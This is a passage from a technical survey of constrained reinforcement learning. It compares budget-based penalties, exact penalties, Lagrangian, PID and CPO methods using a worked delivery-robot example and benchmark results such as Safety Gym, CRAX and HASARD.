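Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips a day and has a budget of two collisions. The short route earns 10 and the long route 6, as before. Each short trip has a 20 percent chance of causing one collision and never causes more. The operator subtracts w from the reward for every collision after the second.

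Once the robot has had two collisions, crossing the square gains it 4 but carries a one in five chance of a penalty of w, so it takes the long route if w is above 20. Before its second collision it always crosses, because saving the budget for later would not help. One unit of budget allows at most five crossings on average, worth 4 each, so it is worth at most 20. A crossing uses up a unit one time in five, so the expected loss is at most the 4 gained.

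| Robot | Return per day | Collisions per day | Days with more than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under an average limit of two a day | 100 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Fixed penalty above 20 for every collision | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Must never exceed two, but cannot see its collisions so far | 68 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Sees its budget and pays more than 20 for each collision beyond it | 90.3 | 1.5 | 0% |

The last robot never has a third collision, and its return is less than 10% below the highest. The robot that cannot detect its collisions can risk only two crossings a day, because both might end in a collision.

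The main advantage of this kind of penalty is that its weight can be too small but, in principle, not too large. A penalty of 1,000 beyond the budget produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 21, whereas a fixed penalty of 1,000 for every collision keeps the robot out of the square altogether. The penalty of 1,000 beyond the budget also still works if the operator doubles the delivery rewards.

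The budget puts more of the risk on people who use the square in the morning. The robot crosses the square on its first trip every day, but on its tenth trip on only 44 percent of days. An operator who thinks this is unfair would need a separate budget for each part of the day.

### Sauté RL and the unbounded penalty

Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) removes the need to choose a weight. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) summarizes its rule as giving the agent its normal reward while the remaining budget is at least zero, and minus infinity once it is negative. Any policy with any chance of exceeding the budget then has an expected return of minus infinity. So if some policy is certain to stay within the budget, the best policy stays within it with probability 1, which is the almost-sure limit described earlier.

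If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, they all have an expected return of minus infinity, so the return can't be used to rank them. This can easily happen because many algorithms keep some randomness in every action. Learning algorithms also can't average infinite numbers, so in practice the penalty must be large but finite, and the guarantee then depends on its size.

Sauté RL tracks a discounted budget by dividing the running total by γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a cost at the start of an episode has grown about 150-fold by step 500. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried both a discounted budget and a plain running total in their own algorithm and found the discounted budget much worse. They use the plain total, which matches how benchmarks count costs. Their algorithm also earned more reward than standard algorithms combined with Sauté RL in all sixteen navigation tasks they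 tested.

### A finite penalty on bad episodes

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a finite alternative. An episode has no penalty if its total cost D stays within the limit d, and a penalty of λD otherwise. The agent receives the penalty for all its cost so far at the step when it exceeds the limit, then λ for each further unit of cost. The delivery robot would receive a penalty of 3λ for its third collision and λ for its fourth.

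Their guarantee rests on a short argument. Let R* be the highest return any policy can earn, and R_0 the highest return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. The policy that earns R_0 pays no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty must do at least as well. It cannot earn more than R* before penalties, so its expected penalty is at most R* − R_0. The cost it incurs in bad episodes, averaged over all episodes, is therefore at most (R* − R_0)/λ, which shrinks as λ grows. Jiang and colleagues show that the expected total cost is within the limit whenever

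λ ≥ (R* − R_0)/φ,

where φ is d minus the most cost that any policy can incur, on average, through episodes that stay within the limit. For the delivery robot, R* = 100, R_0 = 90.3 and φ = 0.48, so a weight of 20 is enough. The same argument covers chance constraints. In an earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), they prove that the chance of a bad episode is at most α if λ is at least (R* − R_0)/(αd). A weight of about 97 therefore guarantees that the robot exceeds two collisions on at most 5 percent of days.

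These bounds are conservative. In the example, a weight of 11 is enough to keep the robot from ever risking a third collision. But with a weight between 11 and 20, if a cyclist runs into the robot on the long route and causes its third collision, the robot then crosses the square on every remaining trip. It has already incurred the large penalty, and each further collision adds a penalty of only λ.

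The theorem also guarantees only feasibility. If the limit really is an average of two collisions a day, the best feasible policy earns 100 and the penalized robot earns 90.3. An example from the paper has the same problem. Two risky routes each earn 8 and cost 5, a safer one earns 3 and costs 3, the limit is 4, and the agent must use each route at least 10 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues point out that their penalty produces a safe policy at a weight of 1.1, while an ordinary penalty on all cost needs a weight of 2.6. Both weights lead to the same policy, which earns 4 at an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). Using the safer route half the time would earn 5.5 and meet the limit exactly. Neither penalty produces that policy, because both are still weighted sums when the limit is on an average.

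Jiang and colleagues also write that a large enough penalty always leads to a feasible policy, and that methods based on Lagrange multipliers lack this property. That seems too strong, because raising a fixed weight on all cost also eventually leads to a feasible policy, provided some policy's cost is strictly below the threshold. But when the penalty is larger than necessary, the return is 60 with the fixed penalty and 90.3 with the budget.

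### What the experiments credit to the budget

Jiang and colleagues tested two algorithms. In a grid world with pits and a cost limit of 2, both met the limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two earlier constrained methods did not. On two navigation tasks with a limit of 15, their algorithm Safe SAC earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. But besides applying the penalty, Safe SAC learns to predict future cost and picks only actions that keep the cost so far plus the predicted cost within the limit. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the penalty is enough by itself.

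Moghimi and Ávila Pires separated the effects of the components more clearly by comparing several versions of their algorithm on the driving task described earlier, with a budget of 25. All versions adjust the weight on the cost during training, but they differ in whether the policy receives the budget as an input and whether the weight applies to all cost or only to the excess.

| Version | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
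|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the budget, limit on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Sees the budget, limit on average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Sees the budget, penalty on the excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Same, trained on many budgets at once | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Giving the agent its budget as an input made almost no difference until the penalty also depended on the budget. The excess penalty then nearly eliminated episodes that went over budget, but it reduced the return by about 18 percent. Training on many budgets recovered half of that loss, but more episodes went over budget. The benchmark's usual standard checks only the average cost, and by that standard the agent without the budget input did better than both agents trained with the excess penalty.

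The approach extends to several budgets. In a harder version of the task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the car separate budgets of 15 for entering hazard zones, touching vases and moving them. The car earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, whereas with a single merged budget it earned a reward of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2.

### A penalty with a bounded slope

Episodes give a budget a natural point at which to start afresh. Yu and colleagues study tasks that never end, such as controlling a wireless transmitter, where the limit applies to the long-run average. They add the accumulated violation z to the state. It rises on unsafe steps and falls on safe ones, so a good stretch can pay for a bad one. The reward for a step that changes z to z′ is then

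r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ is zero for negative z and rises with positive z. This has the form of the harmless hints of Ng and colleagues, in which all potentials cancel except those at the ends. Here the end is what matters. Without discounting, the total over T steps is the ordinary reward minus Φ of the final accumulated violation, so the agent pays for whatever it has not made good.

If Φ were quadratic, the penalty for one more unsafe step would keep growing as violations accumulated, and such large rewards would spoil the guarantees on learning. Yu and colleagues use a function that starts out quadratic and then becomes linear, which caps the penalty per unit of violation. They prove that the total violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy both grow only in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per step tends to zero. No computationally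 efficient algorithm had previously achieved this rate under such general assumptions. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and known rewards and costs. It does not limit the number of unsafe steps, because safe steps offset unsafe ones.

### Exact penalties

The penalties so far apply to individual runs, whereas the excess-cost penalty introduced in the case against fixed weights, κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d), applies to the policy's average cost. Researchers call it an exact penalty because a finite weight κ can recover the constrained optimum, as any weight above 20 does for the delivery robot. If the robot's average number of collisions per trip exceeds the limit of 0.05 by x, its return is 7 + 20x, so each unit of excess adds 20 to the return and κ to the penalty.

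The general proof compares the penalized return with the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ*. If κ is at least λ*, the penalty is at least λ*(J_c − d), so the penalized return never exceeds the Lagrangian. When there is no duality gap, the Lagrangian never exceeds the best feasible return. The constrained optimum achieves that return with no penalty, so it is also optimal for the penalized problem.

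In the robot's problem, a smooth penalty cannot bring collisions down to the limit at any finite weight, because a small enough excess adds more reward than penalty. With a quadratic penalty βx², where x is the excess over the limit, the robot maximizes 7 + 20x − βx² and settles at x = 10/β. A weight of 1,000 leaves it with 0.06 collisions per trip, and a weight of 10,000 with 0.051. A logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, instead keeps the agent some distance inside the limit, and it needs a feasible policy to start from.

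Smooth penalties are still useful because gradient methods handle them more easily. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* uses a quadratic penalty for agents that explore as evenly as possible under a constraint. It proves that the last policy of a training run is within a chosen ε of both the best value and the limit. Earlier guarantees for this problem applied only to averages over the run, so they did not give the operator a single policy to use.

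### P3O and its critics

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added an exact penalty to the standard algorithm PPO to make P3O. They prove that, for each policy update, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The proof assumes that the constrained solution also optimizes the Lagrangian, which may not hold for restricted policies such as neural networks. κ also has to be strictly larger than the multiplier, not equal to it. At κ = 20, the delivery robot's penalized return is 7 for every share of short trips from a quarter upwards, so infeasible policies tie with the best feasible one.

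An agent cannot compute a new policy's average cost exactly before running it, so P3O estimates the cost from data gathered with the old policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the penalty weight κ. The designer therefore wants κ to exceed an unknown multiplier, but not by much. P3O can raise κ step by step during an update, or rescale the reward and cost estimates to a standard size so that one fixed κ suits different tasks.

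On the circling-ant task described earlier, with a cost limit of 50, P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46. A constrained version of PPO with an adjusted multiplier earned 190 at a cost of 28, well below the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, earned 214 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 58. In a second task, where a robot gathers apples among bombs, P3O earned 4.57 and constrained PPO earned 3.49, both at costs close to the limit.

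Later papers were more critical of P3O. *CSPO* argues that the large weights P3O relies on can amplify gradient errors. On a task in which a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, P3O earned a reward of about 1,255, roughly twice as much as constrained PPO, but the paper's own method earned about 1,692 at a much lower cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), objects that P3O does nothing until the agent has exceeded the limit, and then changes the learning signal abruptly. Their method also rewards the agent for staying below the limit, with a bonus that levels off as the cost falls.

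Hazra and colleagues state that a large enough weight still recovers the constrained optimum, but the delivery robot is a counterexample. With a weight of 40 and a bonus capped at 0.4, it settles at about 0.043 collisions per trip rather than 0.05. Many operators would welcome the margin, but the designer is again rewarding the agent for safety beyond the threshold, and the size of the bonus affects the final collision rate.

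### Ending the episode after a violation

A third family of methods has no explicit penalty. An agent that violates a constraint loses future reward, either because the episode ends or because the algorithm scales the reward down. These methods are simple and can work well. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the best earlier result from a model-free agent on their car task came from a method that ends the episode. It earned a reward of 22.1 within the limit, compared with 33.3 for their own algorithm.

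Constraints as Terminations, a method popular for walking robots, scales down the reward through a termination probability δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies it to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Each step's reward is multiplied by the probability that the episode has not yet terminated, which is the product of 1 − δ over the steps up to that point. Violating a soft constraint, such as a joint speed limit, gives a δ of at most 0.25, while violating a hard one, such as by falling, gives a δ of 1.

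A violation also shrinks any other penalties in the reward. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.25 raises the total to −1.5, and one with δ = 1 raises it to 0, so the agent gains by violating the constraint. This is likely in practice because the movements that use the most power are often those that exceed the limits on torque and speed. With rewards for good behaviour instead of penalties, the robot had no hard violations and spent as little as a tenth as much time in soft violation as an unconstrained robot.

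The paper describes soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees, and hard constraints as leaving no room for a trade-off. The latter is true only when the agent knows that an action will cause a violation. Suppose the delivery robot loses that trip's reward and stops for the day after a third collision. On the last trip, crossing the square earns 8 on average and the long route earns 6, so the robot crosses even with its collision budget used up. It also crosses on the trip before. The threat of losing future reward is weak when little remains, so a designer would need to add an explicit penalty.

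### Are constraints needlessly restrictive?

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue more directly for penalties in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. They argue that constraints limit exploration and the set of permitted policies, whereas a penalty can leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also point out that an agent with a collision cost of 0 or 1 has to collide many times before it can predict collisions.

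An alternative penalty uses a hand-written rule, such as "do not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead". When the rule applies, the program samples similar situations and checks what the robot's neural network would do in each. If the network would drive forward in 7 out of 10, the penalty is 0.7. After each unsafe event, the program adds a new rule for the area around it. In simulated navigation and standard benchmark tasks, this penalty led to much less unsafe behaviour than other methods while preserving good returns.

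The experiments support the point about information, because the winning agent had information about danger that the others had to discover. They do not show that a plain penalty beats a constraint, since agents with a plain penalty on collisions were among those that did worse. The argument about exploration is also weak, because a penalty that leaves an unsafe optimal policy unchanged does not make it safe. (Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that in navigation the optimal policy does change.) They also cite *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* as evidence for penalties, but that method adjusts its penalty until the agent meets a threshold, so most researchers would call it a constrained method.

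### What is left of the dispute

Apart from the penalty of Marchesini and colleagues, these methods still require the designer to specify a cost signal separate from the reward and a limit on that cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The operator of the robot with a budget still has to decide that two collisions a day are acceptable, and a regulator can still dispute that number. The main claims of Ray and colleagues therefore still hold, and they could accept P3O or a budget for enforcing a constraint.

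When the state includes the remaining cost budget, a single reward can express a limit on the cost of each episode. For such limits, a penalty may be more natural than a constraint, but a reward can't express a limit on average cost across episodes in the same way.

The designer also still has to set the penalty weight, which must exceed a critical value that is usually unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest raising the weight gradually from zero until the policy is feasible, or lowering it from a large value if the agent becomes too cautious. A designer who does this between training runs is manually tuning a weight that a Lagrangian method would adjust during a single run.

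## How constrained algorithms set the penalty, and how well they do

Most constrained algorithms still subtract a weighted cost from the reward, but they change the weight during training. The designer supplies the threshold d, a starting value for the multiplier λ, and a step size η. The algorithm then repeats a loop:

1. Improve the policy for the reward minus λ times the cost, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
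2. Act under the new policy for a batch of episodes.
3. Measure the average cost C per episode.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The last step raises λ when the cost is above the threshold and lowers it otherwise. Researchers call this a Lagrangian or primal-dual method.

### The loop on the delivery robot

Suppose each round of the loop covers many trips, and the robot always takes the route that is best for the current λ. Let λ start at 1 and the step size be 50. A round of short trips has 0.2 collisions per trip, which is 0.15 above the limit, so λ rises by 7.5. A round of long trips has none, so λ falls by 2.5. The robot prefers the short route when λ is below 20.

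| Round | λ | Route | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Short | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8.5 | Short | 0.2 |
| 3 | 16 | Short | 0.2 |
| 4 | 23.5 | Long | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | Long | 0 |
| 6 | 18.5 | Short | 0.2 |
| 7 | 26 | Long | 0 |
| 8 | 23.5 | Long | 0 |
| 9 | 21 | Long | 0 |
| 10 | 18.5 | Short | 0.2 |

From round 6, the sequence repeats every four rounds, with one round of short trips in each cycle. Over a cycle, the robot averages 0.05 collisions per trip and a return of 7, the same as the best feasible policy. As with the alternating weights described earlier, no single round uses that policy, and in the last round the robot either always crosses the square or never does.

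The first three rounds all violate the limit because λ starts too low. With a step size of 5 instead of 50, the first 26 rounds would violate it.

### Why the cost overshoots

This robot switches routes completely as soon as λ passes 20, but a neural network changes gradually, so its behaviour lags behind the penalty. Suppose the robot instead shifts its share of short trips, p, by 0.02 × (4 − 0.2λ) after each round. The term in brackets is the gain from replacing a long trip with a short one, after subtracting the penalty. The robot starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 20, the correct multiplier.

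At first the robot has 0.1 collisions per trip, so λ rises and p falls. After about eight rounds p reaches 0.25, but λ has climbed to about 32, so p keeps falling until the robot has almost stopped using the short route. λ then falls, and it is still falling when p rises back past 0.25, so p overshoots upward. The cycle repeats about every 31 rounds. Collisions average out to the limit, but about half the rounds exceed it. A smaller step size slows the swings but doesn't narrow them.

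Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They recognized it from control engineering, where adding up all past violations, as the usual multiplier update does, is called integral control. A badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls.

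Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which damping comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. In the robot's problem, both are straight lines in p, so nothing damps the swings. Stooke and colleagues also say that proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which may allow many unsafe rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

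### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues address this with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The integral term is the old update. The proportional term adds an amount that depends on the current violation, and the derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing.

For the delivery robot, a proportional gain of 500 is enough. An excess of 0.05 collisions per trip then adds 25 to λ at once, and this addition disappears when the robot is back at the limit. In the run described above, the robot now exceeds the limit for only four rounds. Its share of short trips dips to about 0.21 and then climbs slowly to 0.25. The extra terms vanish once the cost is steady at the threshold, so they don't change where the process can settle.

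The gain has to suit the noise in the measurements, though. In a round of 100 trips, a robot exactly at the limit has five collisions on average, but it will often have seven by chance. With a gain of 500, those two extra collisions add 10 to λ even though the robot's average is still at the limit. The derivative term can anticipate a violation, but it is riskier still because it may make the process unstable.

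Researchers disagree about how much PID control helps. Stooke and colleagues used it to set a new record on Safety Gym, but an appendix to *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write that both methods still oscillate and often violate constraints, because they are sensitive to their parameters and react late. Their controller, which comes from another branch of control engineering, cut violations by up to 74 percent.

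Adding a quadratic penalty on the violation, while keeping the multiplier, also damps the swings. Stooke and colleagues show that this has a similar effect to the proportional term. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses such a penalty to stabilize agents that learn from stored experience, and reports costs within the threshold on every task tested.

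Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that a multiplier reacts only after a violation. They replace it with a logarithmic barrier that, to keep learning stable, becomes a straight line just before the limit. The designer chooses the line's slope, τ. In the delivery robot example, with τ = 40, the barrier alone would hold the robot at about 0.049 collisions per trip, with almost no loss of return. With τ = 10, the penalty never becomes steep enough to outweigh the 20 units of return that each extra collision brings, so the robot always crosses the square. The designer must therefore again choose a number larger than an unknown critical weight.

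### Keeping the multiplier running after training

The loop may never settle on one good policy, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep it running during deployment. They make λ part of the state and train the agent on many values of λ, so that it learns a good policy for each. Once deployed, the system continues to measure cost and update λ, and the agent follows the policy for the current value.

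The delivery robot learns a simple policy: take the short route when λ is below 20 and the long route when it is above. The updates then produce the cycle in the table for as long as the robot runs. In the monitoring task described earlier, where no fixed weights work, when the agent has spent too long in one place, the weight of that place falls and the weight of the neglected place rises, so the agent moves on.

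Their theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. The long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed its requirement. If a short trip counts as its expected 0.2 collisions, B is 0.15 for the delivery robot. A step size of 50 then guarantees a return within about 0.56 of the optimal 7. (The actual cycle loses nothing.)

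This replaces the coin flip, which an operator might find hard to justify, with a written rule for when the robot crosses the square. But the robot now needs reliable collision sensors for its whole working life, not only in training. If a sensor fails and registers no collisions, λ falls to zero and the robot crosses the square on every trip. The guarantee also holds only over the long run, so people in the square still face whole rounds in which the robot takes the short route on every trip.

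### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is the 2017 algorithm that Achiam and colleagues tested on the circling ant. At each update, it uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect return and cost. It then chooses the change that increases return most while keeping the predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. The closeness requirement defines a trust region, whose size δ limits the average difference between the two policies' choices of action. CPO calculates the weight on the cost anew at each update instead of gradually adjusting a multiplier from round to round.

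With perfect data, this would work ideally in the delivery robot's problem, because return and cost are both linear in p and the predictions are therefore exact. A robot that starts at p = 0.05 would raise p step by step to 0.25 and stop there. With real data, it can fail. About five of every 100 trips at p = 0.05 take the short route, and the chance that all five avoid a collision is about a third. In that case, the algorithm would estimate that the short route is harmless and raise p as far as the trust region allows.

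Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can overshoot. If the algorithm solves the update exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy before going back to the old one. The square of 1 − γ in the denominator makes this bound very loose. Take δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The bound is then d + 140, although an agent that is unsafe on every single step has a discounted cost of only 100. To guarantee an overshoot of at most 1, the designer would have to make δ about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would take correspondingly long.

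Achiam and colleagues were aware of the problem. They derived an update that never violates the constraint if it starts from a feasible policy, but judged its steps too small to be practical. They proposed CPO as a compromise and describe its guarantee as near-satisfaction of the constraint. CPO's implementation departs further from the theory because it approximates the update and estimates every quantity from samples.

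### The Safety Gym experiment of 2019

Safety Gym was a harder common test for these algorithms. Ray and colleagues built three robots: Point, which slides and turns on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot had to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Each of these three tasks had two levels of obstacle density, for a total of 18 environments. The layout changed at random in every episode, so the agent could not memorize a safe path.

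They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Each environment had three random seeds (independent repetitions) and the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The algorithms included PPO, its older relative TRPO, versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. Violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds 25, divided by the same amount for unconstrained PPO.

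| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but removed only about 40 percent of the excess cost, and with Doggo it was no safer than an algorithm that ignores cost. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO, and noted that their result contradicts the 2017 paper, in which CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Their version of CPO also left out a learned predictor of failures that the earlier version had used.

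The most discouraging result was for Doggo. It learned to walk and reach its goals with unconstrained algorithms, but with PPO-Lagrangian it stayed within the limit by making no progress toward them. More crowded layouts also reduced PPO-Lagrangian's return, though less severely, from 0.354 at the easier level to 0.126 at the harder one.

Satisfying a safety constraint lowers the best possible return, as it does for the delivery robot, whose best feasible return is 7 out of 10. A return of 0.24 therefore doesn't mean that the algorithm missed three quarters of the return it could have achieved safely. Nobody knew the best feasible return in these environments, so the experiment could not show how much of the shortfall came from the constraint and how much from the algorithm. Ray and colleagues had also tuned the algorithms by hand, and warned against treating the results as the best that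 each could do.

*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more robots, found a similar division. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while methods related to CPO kept returns high but became less safe on robots with many joints. But on robot arms, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task at all.

### Where results stand in 2026

The largest recent comparison is CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps with ten seeds each. The limit was again 25. A "win" in the table means the highest reward among the algorithms that met the limit.

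| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Within the limit, of 24 settings | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier, plain update | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Multiplier, PID update | 19 | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | Remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Exact penalty on excess cost | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with a cost bound | 20 | 6 |
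| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, otherwise reduces cost | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian is still the most reliable at meeting the limit but rarely earns the most reward. At the lowest difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian and the fixed penalty each met the limit on seven of the eight tasks. At the highest, PPO-Lagrangian met it on all eight and the fixed penalty on two. Adjusting the penalty weight therefore made a larger difference when the tasks were harder.

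*CSPO* compares 12 constrained and penalty methods on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds. Its own method adds a temporary correction to the multiplier whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction is stronger where the cost is less sensitive to changes in the policy. The table gives the return on four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Algorithm | Ant under a speed limit | Humanoid under a speed limit | Car reaching goals | Point reaching goals |
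|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 (24.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 27.7 (26.8) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PPO with PID | 3,190 (25.3) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6.2 (24.6) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CPO | 3,056 (19.6) | 6,213 (18.3) | 26.7 (27.4) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| CSPO | 3,232 (24.5) | 6,497 (18.0) | 27.1 (24.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CPO does far better here than its reputation from 2019 suggests. It stays within the limit on both legged robots and exceeds it only slightly on the two goal tasks. Legged robots can also now earn high returns under a constraint, although running straight ahead under a speed limit is much easier than what Doggo had to do. CSPO was the only one of these four to meet the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always earn the highest return. On a task with a running two-legged "cheetah", FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO earned 2,008.

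These figures are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, so an algorithm whose cost swings widely around 25 can look as if it had settled there, as the delivery robot's cycle would.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents SDLA, a method that computes λ directly from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting it in small steps. SDLA adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return, then sets λ in proportion to the amount by which the sum exceeds the cost limit d. If all episodes cost about the same, the two averages are nearly equal, so the penalty begins when the average cost passes about half the limit.

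SDLA was tested on HASARD, a set of six first-person video-game tasks at three difficulty levels, where the agent sees only the screen. It met the cost limit in all 18 settings, and in six of them it also earned more reward than a human player who also stayed within the limits. PPO with PID control met the limit in only nine settings but never exceeded it by more than 5 percent. Plain PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in three settings and exceeded it by less than 15 percent in all but one of the others.

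Counts of this kind understate how well an algorithm does if it aims exactly at the limit, because noise will put it slightly over about half the time. SDLA aims lower, but caution does not explain its whole advantage, since it earned more reward than the PID version in 17 of the 18 settings and incurred less cost in all of them. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Yu and colleagues took the other methods' results from archived runs.

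They also measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training. On the ant task, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in 38.7 percent of updates and SDLA in 6.7 percent, with almost the same final reward. SDLA's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so large changes in the multiplier are not a problem in themselves, as long as they happen at the right time.

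The best algorithm varies between benchmarks. FOCOPS is the strongest method on navigation in CRAX, but on *CSPO*'s Point task it had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 30.8, both worse than PPO-Lagrangian's. PID control earned more than the plain update in every HASARD setting, but its performance collapsed on *CSPO*'s navigation tasks. Scores are also imprecise when few seeds are used. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 percent confidence interval for a final score extends about 40 percent of the mean to either side with three seeds, and 22 percent with five. The return gap between the two Lagrangian methods in 2019 may therefore be partly due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why CPO's violations were more than twenty times larger than theirs.

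Constrained algorithms have clearly improved since the tests in which the Doggo robot stood still, but an engineer still couldn't pick one for a new robot and trust it. They do worse when they have to learn from camera images. In CRAX, no method learned anything useful from images on five of the eight tasks, not even unconstrained PPO.

### Whether this is still a penalty

In any single round, a Lagrangian method is a penalty method, and a sceptic can fairly describe it as an automatic search for the weight within one training run. Unlike a fixed penalty, however, it adjusts the weight when the rewards change. Suppose the operator doubles the delivery rewards while the robot is in its cycle, which raises the critical weight from 20 to 40. λ climbs from 18.5 to 26, 33.5 and 41, and the robot makes short trips at the first three of these four values. λ then cycles between 38.5 and 46, and the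 robot again makes short trips in one round out of four. A fixed penalty of 30 never recovers from the same change, as the earlier example showed.

Constrained algorithms use a penalty, but the designer specifies a limit, and the algorithm keeps checking behaviour against it. That check is only as reliable as the measured cost, and it stops when training ends unless the operator keeps updating λ, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose.

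Constrained algorithms may only move the tuning elsewhere. Instead of a penalty weight, the designer chooses a step size and a starting value for λ, and, with PID control, three gains. *CSPO* adds a parameter α, set to 0.85 for walking robots and 0.3 for navigation in its main results. The paper lists the dependence of the best value on the task as a limitation, but it also gives a rule that sets α automatically. Stooke and colleagues evidently saw the same difficulty, because they propose a way to make their gains independent of the relative scales of reward and cost.

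The best evidence on this comes from CRAX, in which Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of each method. The cost of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit in most configurations. Tuning still matters a great deal, but mostly for reward, which depended far more on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, lowering the setting that limits how much PPO changes its policy per update raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

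This supports the reply by Ramirez and colleagues that a poor step size, unlike a poor penalty weight, doesn't change the problem being solved. With the plain or PID update, the cost can settle only at the threshold or, if the limit doesn't bind, below it. Some of the newest methods partly lose this property. In SDLA, the parameter that scales λ also affects where the cost settles. Yu and colleagues prove that the method finds the exact constrained optimum only if that parameter has a particular value, which they calculate from the optimal multiplier. A designer who already knew that multiplier would have little need for the algorithm. In practice a range of values seems to work, as final costs on the ant task stayed below 25 for every value they tried. The costs settled below the limit rather than at it, which many operators would prefer.

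## Whether constraints keep an agent safe while it learns

An agent that ends its training exactly at the limit may have exceeded it for most of the run, as the delivery robot does when its multiplier starts too low. Unless somebody tells an agent in advance how much each action counts toward the limit, it has to find out by trying them.

### Measuring harm over a whole training run

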